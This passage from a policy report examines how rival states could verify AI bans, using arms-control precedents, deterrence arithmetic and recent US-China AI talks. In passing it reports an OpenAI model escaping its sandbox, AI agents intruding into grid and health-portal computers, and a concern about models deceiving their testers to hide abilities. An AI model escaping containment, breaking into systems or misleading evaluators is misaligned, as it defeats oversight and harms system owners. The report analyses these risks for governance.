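That history supports keeping fact-finding separate from blame. Russia's vetoes ended the body that named perpetrators, but the Fact-Finding Mission continued and investigated Douma the following year. For a grid attack, one team could establish whether someone had broken into the computers and whether the evidence pointed to an AI agent. A second could try to identify the operator and whoever gave the order. A state that would reject the second team might accept the first, particularly if its own grid could be the next target.

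The first team would not need a large permanent organization. Governments could nominate people and laboratories in advance and pay for an investigation only when one happens, as they do with the UN's roster. The people on the roster still have to practice, and UNODA's *The Secretary-General's Mechanism* (2026) records that training in 2026 covered transporting infectious material and working safely in the field. Experts on AI incidents would need to rehearse preserving a computer's memory, copying logs and testing an agent without letting it reach the internet.

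States would also have to settle routine practical matters, such as how long operators keep logs and whom an inspector calls on arrival. The OPCW has found even such matters difficult. In May 2025, 28 years after the Convention took effect, 51 of its 193 members had not designated a point of entry for inspection teams.

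## Detection before harm and detection after harm

Even the fastest investigation of a chemical attack in Syria produced its findings after people had died. A ban that exposed the danger earlier would be better. People often rank the three kinds of AI ban on that basis, arguing that a verifier catches a breach of a capability ban before any harm, a breach of a behavior ban as the harm begins, and a breach of a use ban only afterward.

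This ranking is roughly right about when the breaches happen. In the grid example, a state breaches the capability clause when it finishes training the model, the behavior clause when an agent enters a grid computer, and the use clause when it attacks. But the verifier may anticipate a breach or learn of it long after it happens.

| Stage | Evidence under a capability ban | Evidence under a behavior ban | Evidence under a use ban |
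|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Unusual use of chips, or a talkative employee | Misbehavior by an agent during its own training | Orders or money from a military unit |
| Testing | A high score | An agent that leaves the test network | Rehearsals on a replica grid |
| Deployment | Abilities that testers missed | Alarms from monitoring | Software purchases and staff training |
| First misbehavior or misuse | An act that only a capable model could perform | The intrusion itself | An intruder mapping the grid |
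| Harm | The scale of the damage | The victim's records | The blackout and its apparent purpose |
| Attribution | Whose model it was | Who ran the agent | Who gave the order |

Inspectors enforcing a capability ban may find a dangerous model before it harms anyone, but too late to remove it. Suppose they test a rival's model a month after training and find that it can black out a city. The rival could have copied the weights to a hidden computer on the first day. If it did, it can delete the declared file in front of the inspectors and keep the ability. The verifier would still have time to warn its grid operators.

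A behavior ban can give an earlier warning. OpenAI's long-running model got out of its sandbox during limited internal use, and the company added safeguards before restoring access. A verifier with access to the company's records of the incident would have known about the problem well before any wide release. Without them, it might have learned nothing for weeks, as reportedly happened to the Australian government after the Medicare intrusion.

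A verifier can also detect some forbidden uses before the main harm occurs. An attacker usually has to explore a grid's computers before it can cut the power, and the operator may notice. Anthropic detected the GTG-1002 espionage campaign while it was still running. However, the nuclear test ban shows that evidence of preparations may not entitle anyone to an inspection. To let states act on early signs of an attack, negotiators would have to include preparations in the use clause.

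### What counts as timely

Arms control has a more useful standard than "before harm", which is to compare how long detection takes with how long somebody needs to act. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear sites to check that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. As Cochran (2005) explains in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the document that sets out these safeguards calls for "timely detection" of the diversion of a significant quantity of material. It also aims to deter diversion through the risk of early detection.

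A significant quantity is roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make a bomb. For plutonium, the IAEA sets it at 8 kilograms. The conversion time is how long the state would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a bomb. Inspectors use it to decide how often to visit.

| Starting material | Conversion time | Detection goal, as of 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7 to 10 days | 1 month |
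| Unused compounds of the same materials | 1 to 3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in used reactor fuel | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

These conversion times assume that the state has already built the factories it needs and tested the rest of the bomb. Cochran calculated that American scientists made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less, so the shortest conversion time, 7 to 10 days, seemed reasonable. But a one-month detection goal would let a state finish the parts about three weeks before inspectors noticed. He added that even a month was too short for diplomatic pressure to stop the program.

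Jennekens and Lovett (1989), in *The Role of Timeliness in IAEA Safeguards*, found that inspectors also disagreed widely about how to define timeliness and how much of it the system needed.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, American officials in the 1970s called a treaty adequately verifiable if they could detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond and offset the threat. The Reagan administration called its standard "effective" verification and wanted to catch lesser violations as well, because tolerating them was politically damaging. In practice, though, officials defended treaties in much the same terms as before.

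Paul Nitze, an American arms negotiator, applied this test to the INF Treaty in a 1987 speech, reproduced in the CIA's declassified *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1988). He admitted that the Soviet Union could hide a missile on its territory. But he argued that it could not test hidden missiles, train troops to use them or maintain their bases without the United States noticing, so a few hidden missiles would not amount to a usable force.

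This argument is much weaker for AI models. A state can test a hidden model on a replica grid indoors, with a small team and no visible base. A copy of the model's weights doesn't deteriorate without maintenance, as hidden missiles do. It may become less useful as defenders fix the flaws it can exploit, but its owner could train it further.

### How long a verifier would have

An AI equivalent of the conversion time depends on where the violator starts. The table below uses the rates from the discussion of computing power and the illustrative assumption that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP could attack a grid. Like the IAEA's figures, the table's figures apply to a violator that has already made its preparations, including the data center and training methods.

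| Starting point | Next step | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 chips | Train a new model with 10^24 FLOP | 29 days |
| 100,000 chips | Train the same model | 7 hours |
| An older model and 1,000 chips | Train it further with 10^23 FLOP | 3 days |
| Finished weights, one terabyte | Copy them at one gigabit per second | A little over 2 hours |

If the aim is to prevent hidden copies of a model, detection has to come before the violator copies the weights. That means before training ends, and possibly well before, because developers can also copy a partly trained model. Daley therefore wants chips to report on training runs in progress, and a quick procedure for challenging anything suspicious.

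Detection that comes too late for disarmament can still leave time for defense. If a grid operator needs three months to repair its control software, it needs a warning three months before the attack. The copied weights do not defeat this response, because the operator can remove the weakness without finding every copy of the model.

Governments that fear losing an AI race face yet another deadline. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two rivals that agree to pause development while one is six months ahead. If the follower secretly resumes, the leader has to detect this and restart its own program before the follower catches up. Both sides keep acquiring chips during the pause, so a secret program that starts later moves faster:

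| When the follower starts cheating | Time it needs to catch up |
|---|---|
| At the start of the pause | 12 months |
| After 12 months | 8.6 months |
| After 24 months | 5.7 months |

Detection after ten months would be soon enough at the start of the pause but too late a year into it, even though the leader's visible advantage would be the same. Nuclear inspectors have had a much steadier deadline, because the fastest conversion time is still about what American scientists managed in 1945.

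Gan also asks how long both states would be willing to pay for enough monitoring. In the main example, they stop paying after about 19 months, or about 11 if the leader needs two months to restart after an alarm. These figures are illustrations, not forecasts, and they depend on treating a temporary loss of the lead as decisive. In Gan's simulation, however, the original leader still reaches the most advanced level of AI first once the pause ends.

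### When late detection still deters

Late detection can deter a violation if a state expects the eventual punishment to outweigh what it gains in the meantime. Suppose a state gains 10 a month from cheating until the verifier detects it. If the verifier has an 80% chance of detecting the cheating and the punishment is a loss of 60, the expected penalty is 0.8 × 60, or 48.

If detection would come after four months, the violator gains 40 and cheating does not pay. If it would come after six months, the violator gains 60 and cheating pays. Generally, a state has no reason to cheat if:

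g × t > q × L is false

Here g is the monthly gain, t is the number of months until detection, q is the chance of detection and L is the penalty. With these figures, the latest detection that still deters comes at 4.8 months. Changing one assumption at a time moves this deadline:

| Change | Expected penalty | Latest detection that deters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48 | 4.8 months |
| The chance of detection falls to 50% | 30 | 3 months |
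| The penalty doubles to 120 | 96 | 9.6 months |
| Cheating is worth 20 a month | 48 | 2.4 months |
| Governments punish only half the violations they detect | 24 | 2.4 months |
| The gains continue for two months after detection | 48 | 2.8 months |

The verifier can therefore make up for slow detection with a more credible threat of punishment. But such threats have often lacked credibility. According to the Congressional Research Service, many analysts during the Cold War doubted that Washington had the means or the will to respond to Soviet violations. The conservative Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* argued that monitoring had not deterred violations such as the development of the Soviet SS-25 missile. That was advocacy, but later experience with the INF Treaty partly supports the complaint.

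Regular inspections under that treaty ended in 2001, and the United States became aware of a problem with Russian compliance after 2010, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2020). The State Department then found Russia in violation in four successive annual reports, from 2014 to 2017, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2017). The strongest diplomatic response available under the treaty was to leave it, which the United States did not do until August 2019, at least five years after detecting the violation.

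The model may understate the incentive to cheat, because it stops the gains at time t even when the verifier detects nothing. If an undetected violation instead yields gains for a full year, and detection is expected at four months, the average gain is 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 120, or 56. That exceeds the expected penalty of 48, so a state would benefit from cheating. The verifier would have to detect violations within three months to deter them.

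The model also assumes that the gains from cheating arrive evenly over time. But a state that steals a rival's weights, or copies a forbidden AI model to a hidden computer, may get most of the benefit on the first day. If that benefit is 50, cheating is worthwhile even if detection is immediate. Faster monitoring would not help, so the verifier would need a higher chance of detection or a larger penalty.

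False alarms also weaken deterrence. If a state that complies still has a 10% chance of wrongly suffering the penalty, its expected penalty is 6, and the difference between cheating and complying falls from 48 to 42. Penalties can't directly deter an agent's unintended break-in, since nobody decided to commit it. They can only encourage the operator to take more care.

### Harm that nobody can answer

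Proof that comes after the harm is most useful when the victim can recover and respond. If an AI agent causes a two-day blackout, engineers can restore the power, investigators can spend months tracing the attack, and the victim's government can impose sanctions. A would-be violator knows this, so the prospect of even a year-long investigation may deter the attack.

Punishment can deter even permanent harms if the violator can still suffer a penalty and somebody can still impose it. Investigators took almost five years to assign responsibility for the deadly chemical attack at Douma, but the government they named still existed. The prospect of punishment could still influence the next government considering such an attack.

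An AI violation could remove either condition. A state might use a forbidden system to gain a military advantage so large that its rivals no longer dared to punish it, or it might lose control of the system and become one of the victims. In the simple model, the expected penalty must be multiplied by the chance that punishment remains possible. If that chance is 50%, the expected penalty falls from 48 to 24, and if it is zero, proof after the event has no deterrent value.

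A state that expected to destroy itself by breaking a ban would have its own reason to comply, but a leader who thinks the chance of losing control is tiny and the chance of winning the race is large might go ahead anyway.

Deterring most violations may also not be enough when a single successful violation would be catastrophic. In Gan's main example, a 32% chance of timely detection is enough to make cheating unattractive at the start of the pause. But a state that cheated anyway, through recklessness or miscalculation, would have a 68% chance of success. By Gan's formula, reducing that chance to 10% would take six times as much monitoring, which is more than three times the most the two states would agree to pay for.

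### What early detection costs

Verifiers get weaker evidence the earlier they look. A half-finished training run may produce a weapon, a medical tool or a failure. Violations are rare, so if inspectors raise an alarm at every large run that could turn out badly, most alarms will be false.

Early detection also requires more access. Harack and colleagues distinguish four steps: the prover carries out a rule, commits to a record of what it did, lets the verifier check that record, and faces enforcement. The verifier wants little time between these steps, but the prover may want long delays. A year's delay could make an inspection acceptable to the prover, but the inspection would then come too late to stop a dangerous run.

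Secret projects pose an even harder choice because the verifier has to search places that nobody declared. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 candidate ways to check limits on research, including methods for finding covert projects. It ranks them informally, partly by how much they intrude on privacy. A state that relies on informers from the first day of training also has to watch many innocent researchers.

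One alternative is to prevent forbidden work instead of detecting it. Harack and colleagues describe chips that need a license before they run certain computations. This removes the delay in detection on those chips, but whoever controls the licenses could also block permitted work.

Early bans also stop systems that would never have harmed anyone. Harack and colleagues call rules on model creation powerful but blunt, since they block a grid's defenders along with its attackers. Suppose a capability ban blocks 200 models, of which two would each have caused an attack and the other 198 would each have produced 1 unit of benefit. If each attack would do 50 units of damage, the ban prevents 100 units of damage and gives up 198 units of benefit. If each would do 5,000, the ban prevents 10,000 and still gives up 198. The case for acting early therefore depends heavily on how bad the harm would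 be and whether anyone could repair it afterward.

Even when states detect a possible violation early, they can respond cautiously. Daley proposes graduated consequences, such as closer inspection or a suspension of trade privileges. Another inspection would inconvenience an innocent state and expose some of its secrets, but going straight to sanctions after an early alarm could end the agreement.

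## How verifiability shapes the lines that get proposed

Rival states could probably check a limit on computing power after several years of work, so a negotiator who cared most about verification would start with such a limit, as some technical researchers have. The American and Chinese governments have instead promised to keep humans in charge of certain military decisions. Outsiders can hardly observe whether they keep this promise, and neither government has offered a way to check.

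The table compares these promises with earlier proposals. The oldest is the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between leading Chinese and Western scientists. The scientists agreed on it in Beijing 18 months before the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* began.

| Proposal or step | Kind of ban | Evidence needed | Checking provided |
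|---|---|---|---|
| IDAIS Beijing statement, March 2024 | Mostly capability, with one behavior line | Tests of each model, and logs of what it did | Registration at home, proof from developers, an international audit of each country's rules |
| Biden-Xi statement, November 2024 | Use: humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Command procedures and how officers follow them | None |
| *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, September 2025 | Use, behavior and capability, with the choice left to scientists and diplomats | Depends on the line | Asks for auditable verification and an independent body, but sets out no procedures |
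| Compute-limit treaties, such as the MIRI draft of 2025 | A proxy for capability | Chip counts and training records | Chip registry, continuous monitoring and inspections |
| US-China dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | None | Honest and prompt warnings | None |
| Shenzhen understanding, November 2026 | Use: humans take part in military decisions | Orders, software and the conduct of officers | None |

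### What scientists and campaigners have asked for

Three of the Beijing statement's five lines concern what a system is "able to" do: copy or improve itself without human approval, carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks alone, or consistently mislead its designers and regulators. A fourth covers systems that substantially increase people's ability to design weapons of mass destruction. Only the line on seeking power forbids a system to "take actions".

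The line on deception is meant to keep the evidence on the other four reliable, since a model that can mislead its testers can hide a forbidden ability. It is also the hardest line to test, because an honest model and a successful deceiver would both pass.

IDAIS would require developers to show through tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs that their systems won't cross a line. Each country would register large models and training runs at home, which would inform its government about its own companies but not about its rival's. An international audit would check each country's regulations, and a country that failed could lose access to foreign markets. That threat could influence a company with customers abroad, but not a military laboratory.

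The *Global Call* proposes that a future treaty rest on a clear list of prohibitions, auditable verification, and an independent oversight body. The campaign suggests the International Atomic Energy Agency as a model for the inspectors. However, the sample lines in its FAQ include a ban on using AI for mass surveillance, a use that a rival could rarely detect. The organizers held six workshops in five countries and report that the same six dangers came up at every one, from weapons of mass destruction to manipulation and the safety of children. This is useful evidence of agreement about which harms are unacceptable, but it gives little indication of which bans a distrustful state could check.

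The campaign has support in both countries. Its signatories include Z.ai, the Beijing developer of the GLM models, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who signed as an individual. But signing committed them to little, because the campaign endorses no particular line.

The call is for an agreement with "robust enforcement mechanisms" by the end of 2026. The FAQ describes a more modest goal for that date, either a General Assembly resolution that invites negotiations or a ministerial statement that opens them. Nothing Washington and Beijing agreed to in 2026 opens treaty negotiations.

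Compute-limit treaties were designed around what inspectors could verify. The MIRI team chose computing power as a proxy because inspectors could count chips.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (White House account, quoted in Lonergan 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*).

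Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Beijing in May 2026, and China's foreign ministry later confirmed that the two governments would hold formal talks, according to the South China Morning Post (2026). On September 20, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York. American officials proposed a way for the countries to notify each other of AI incidents that threatened national security. Bessent said he wanted the two leading AI powers to move "from opaque to more transparency".

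On September 25, after a summit in Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a communication channel for incidents. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would report.

Specialists quoted in *US, China plan AI incident channel*, from the US government broadcaster VOA, differed on which incidents would trigger a report. Paul Triolo, a technology consultant, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorized access to computers in either country, which is close to the behavior clause in the grid example. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital.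 If an American agent entered a Chinese health portal and took no patient records, as reportedly happened in Australia, the United States would have to report it under Triolo's standard but probably not under Chan's.

Triolo added that both countries would first need laws requiring their companies to report incidents. Otherwise a government could keep its promise to share everything it knew but have little to share.

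Sources told Reuters that the channel was not yet working in mid-November. VOA (2026) reports that the two sides were still relying largely on direct contact between senior officials.

Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations that he expected the two countries to "exchange best practices" for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. The exchange was still a plan, and sharing test methods would be a much smaller step than letting the other side test a model. It could still help later, because a capability ban needs a test that both states accept, and their experts could start arguing about one now. But a state that knows its rival's methods can prepare a model to pass.

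Lonergan classifies the dialogue and the channel as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that help rivals communicate and avoid accidental escalation. She doesn't consider them arms control, because they restrain neither country's AI and include no verification or enforcement. This is less of a weakness in a warning system than it would be in a ban, because a power company that hears about a runaway agent can protect its computers whether or not it trusts the government that sent the warning.

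### The unwritten understanding

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions, but VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks included this. The joint declaration that the two leaders issued with Vladimir Putin on the same day has four points, none of which mentions AI (full text in Xinhua, *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace*, 2026).

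China's public account was broader and vaguer. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), in the state newspaper Global Times, reports that Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's risks and keep it under human control, but it does not mention military decisions. This omission does not prove Bessent wrong, but a government that wanted to hold China to the understanding would have only an American official's description of it.

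Bessent also described it in three ways in one interview. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes all three:

- Humans should always take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes.
- AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".
- Neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved.

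Suppose a ship's defenses automatically shoot down an incoming missile. This breaches the first version, may comply with the second, and complies with the third. If a general approves an air campaign and software then chooses 500 targets without further human approval, the third version permits this too, since a human launched the operation. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report, points out that Washington has not explained whether approval of a whole operation is enough or a commander must confirm each strike. Until the governments settle that, even perfect intelligence on a rival's command posts would not show whether the rival was complying.

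Two later developments, both reported on December 3, changed little. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that a separate military memorandum on preventing accidents is progressing slowly, partly because American officials disagree with one another. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that six American companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year, under a voluntary accord with the White House. They will also announce a process to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". This resembles a behavior prohibition with some checking, and the auditors might produce the kind of incident reports that Triolo says the channel needs. But China would see only what Washington or the companies chose to share.

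### The argument for proposing only verifiable lines

The case against promises like the one in Shenzhen has five steps:

1. A state that limits its AI while its rival doesn't may fall behind.
2. It will therefore keep a ban only if it has good evidence that its rival is keeping it too.
3. Rivals can get that evidence for some bans but not for others.
4. Diplomats have limited time and trust to spend, and a ban that somebody secretly breaks wastes both.
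5. They should therefore propose only bans that rivals can check.

The first two steps don't apply to every ban. Suppose letting software launch missiles would save a government a few minutes, worth 5 units, but would increase its expected losses from an accidental launch by 20 units. The government would keep a human in charge whatever its rival did. A promise to do so needs no verification, but for the same reason it may change very little. The promise could still reassure a rival that was considering automating its own launches out of fear.

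The argument then depends on what "verifiable" means in its third step. If negotiators could propose only what rivals can check today, they would also have to drop compute limits, which Harack and colleagues estimate would take five years of serious preparation to verify. Supporters of the argument presumably mean bans that could become verifiable, but then they have to say how long they would wait. Five years might be reasonable for compute limits, but nobody has a credible date for when rivals could verify a ban on AI that advises commanders.

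The fourth step leaves out a drawback of admitting only verifiable bans. Such a rule steers diplomats toward whatever they can measure, even if the danger is somewhere else. The 1963 treaty that left out underground nuclear tests was still worth having, but it did not stop the nuclear powers from developing new weapons.

Suppose a compute limit addresses 20% of the danger from AI, and states comply 90% of the time because inspectors are watching. The limit then removes 18% of the danger. An unverified ban on AI attacks against infrastructure might address 50% of the danger, but if states comply only 40% of the time, it removes 20%, slightly more than the compute limit. If the states that comply with this ban lose ground to those that break it, and this adds back more than 2% of the total danger, the compute limit is the better choice. The disagreement is therefore largely about how often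 states keep promises that nobody checks, and how much the states that keep them lose by doing so.

Unverified rules can also be useful in ways the argument leaves out. They give officers, engineers and lawyers inside a government something to cite when they object to an order. The *Global Call*'s FAQ notes that more than a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI signed an open letter in early 2026 urging their companies to uphold the limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons that Anthropic had refused to drop. The letter shows that a norm can mobilize people without inspectors, but not that it can stop a government, because the Department of War could still look for other suppliers.

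A rule also gives states a standard to cite when they accuse each other. When American agencies accused Chinese companies of copying American models, China could reply that distillation was common practice. If both states had forbidden it, China would have had to dispute the evidence or admit a breach.

Finally, an unverified ban can prepare the way for a verified one. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but provided for no inspections. Iraq had joined it but still used chemical weapons against Iran in the 1980s. The ban did give UN investigators a rule to apply, and states later built on it with the Chemical Weapons Convention, which provides for inspections. The convention took effect in 1997, 72 years after the protocol, so the precedent is encouraging only if a verified ban on AI can wait that long.

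### The argument for lines that nobody can check yet

Supporters of unverified bans can argue that some of the worst things states could do with AI are the hardest to observe, so a list of only verifiable bans would omit them. Explicitly forbidding these acts makes some officials more reluctant to carry them out and exposes violators to shame if they are found out. Since such a ban needs no new equipment, states can agree on it now and add verification when they have the means. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, makes part of this case to VOA, saying that without clear limits on which decisions must stay with humans, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends. He adds that there are still too few concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start or escalate a war, and wants that work done "before paying a terrible price".

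A state can sign a ban and secretly break it, though secrets tend to come out over time. If a leak or a defector has a 5% chance of exposing a forbidden program each year, the chance of exposure is about 10% within two years and 64% within 20. Fear of public shame may therefore deter a state from starting a program that must stay hidden for decades, but it is a weak deterrent for a state that expects AI to give it a decisive advantage by the end of next year.

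An unverified promise may also do harm by making people think the problem has been dealt with. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) reports that the US defense secretary announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command seven weeks before the Shenzhen understanding. Two Senate bills meant to preserve human judgment in the armed forces, introduced in June, had not passed. The understanding would have some effect without foreign inspection if it helped those bills pass, but it could leave the United States with fewer limits than before if senators decided they no longer needed to act.

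The more serious objection is that a ban no one can verify may bind only the more open country. In the United States, employees can write open letters, reporters can publish leaks and companies can refuse contracts. A Chinese engineer who objected to a secret military program would have far fewer safe ways to do so. An American negotiator could reasonably fear that the ban would restrain the United States but not China.

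This fear can be exaggerated. The same openness didn't prevent American agencies from ordering their staff to stop using Anthropic's products after the company insisted on its limits. An open society also complies partly because of its own laws and voters, which would restrain it even without a treaty. The fear is most justified for uses that a government would otherwise pursue and that its own citizens might expose.

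### What the Biological Weapons Convention shows

Both sides of this argument cite the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975 and has no inspectors. The *Global Call* presents it as proof that enemies can cooperate, because states negotiated it during the Cold War. Most countries have since joined, and no government openly claims a right to biological weapons.

Skeptics point to the Soviet Union, which signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded a large secret program. Defectors described the program to Western governments, and Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992. The United States, the more open of the two countries, had renounced its biological weapons in 1969 and disarmed while the Soviet Union cheated.

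The treaty seems to have made biological weapons shameful without preventing a determined state from building them. Its failure hurt the United States less than it might have, because Washington had already concluded that it could do without biological weapons while it had nuclear ones. Few officials in either capital think they could do without advanced AI. The treaty is therefore a fairly good precedent for banning uses that armies don't especially want, such as letting software launch nuclear missiles by itself, but a poor one for banning the most capable models.

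### Other explanations for the pattern

The difficulty of verifying capability bans can't be the only reason governments avoid them, because governments have chosen use pledges, which are no easier to check.

Beijing may fear a trap. Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese state media and commentators attributed Washington's interest in the September talks to worry that China was gaining the upper hand in AI, and that they expected further American controls whatever happened. Beijing has another reason for caution. In Chow (2026), *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, former American officials say that safety talks offer Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. If so, inspections would reveal even more.

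The same fear could make the most verifiable ban the least acceptable to China. On November 16, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. A treaty registry would show American officials how many chips China has and where they are, information they would want when writing export controls.

Commercial interest is another explanation. Frudd reports that after Shenzhen, Trump told Fox News he would accept "reasonable" AI rules, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value". A cap on training would reduce the value of companies that have invested in larger models, while a promise about who approves an airstrike would not. Commercial interest fits the American record well but explains less about China, where the state has more power to overrule companies.

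The simplest explanation is that neither government wants to limit what its AI can do. Before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xi's public remarks were more cautious, but his call for human control would not limit what models can do either. Bessent said in his CNBC interview that the United States "must stay ahead" and that the two leaders' military understanding had "nothing to do with competition".

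Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the United States and China can agree on. He argues that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so neither has much reason to stop.

These explanations can all be partly true, but they predict different things. If the main obstacle is verification, better equipment should make governments more willing to discuss capability limits. If it is fear of a trap, China might accept devices it had helped build and could inspect, but not American ones. If neither government wants a limit, both will ignore the equipment even when it works. The most optimistic experts estimate that developing the equipment for production would cost tens of millions of dollars, which is very little for either country. Trump and Xi expected to meet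 again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami. An agreement to pay for that work together would be better evidence that they wanted a verifiable ban than another promise to keep humans in control.
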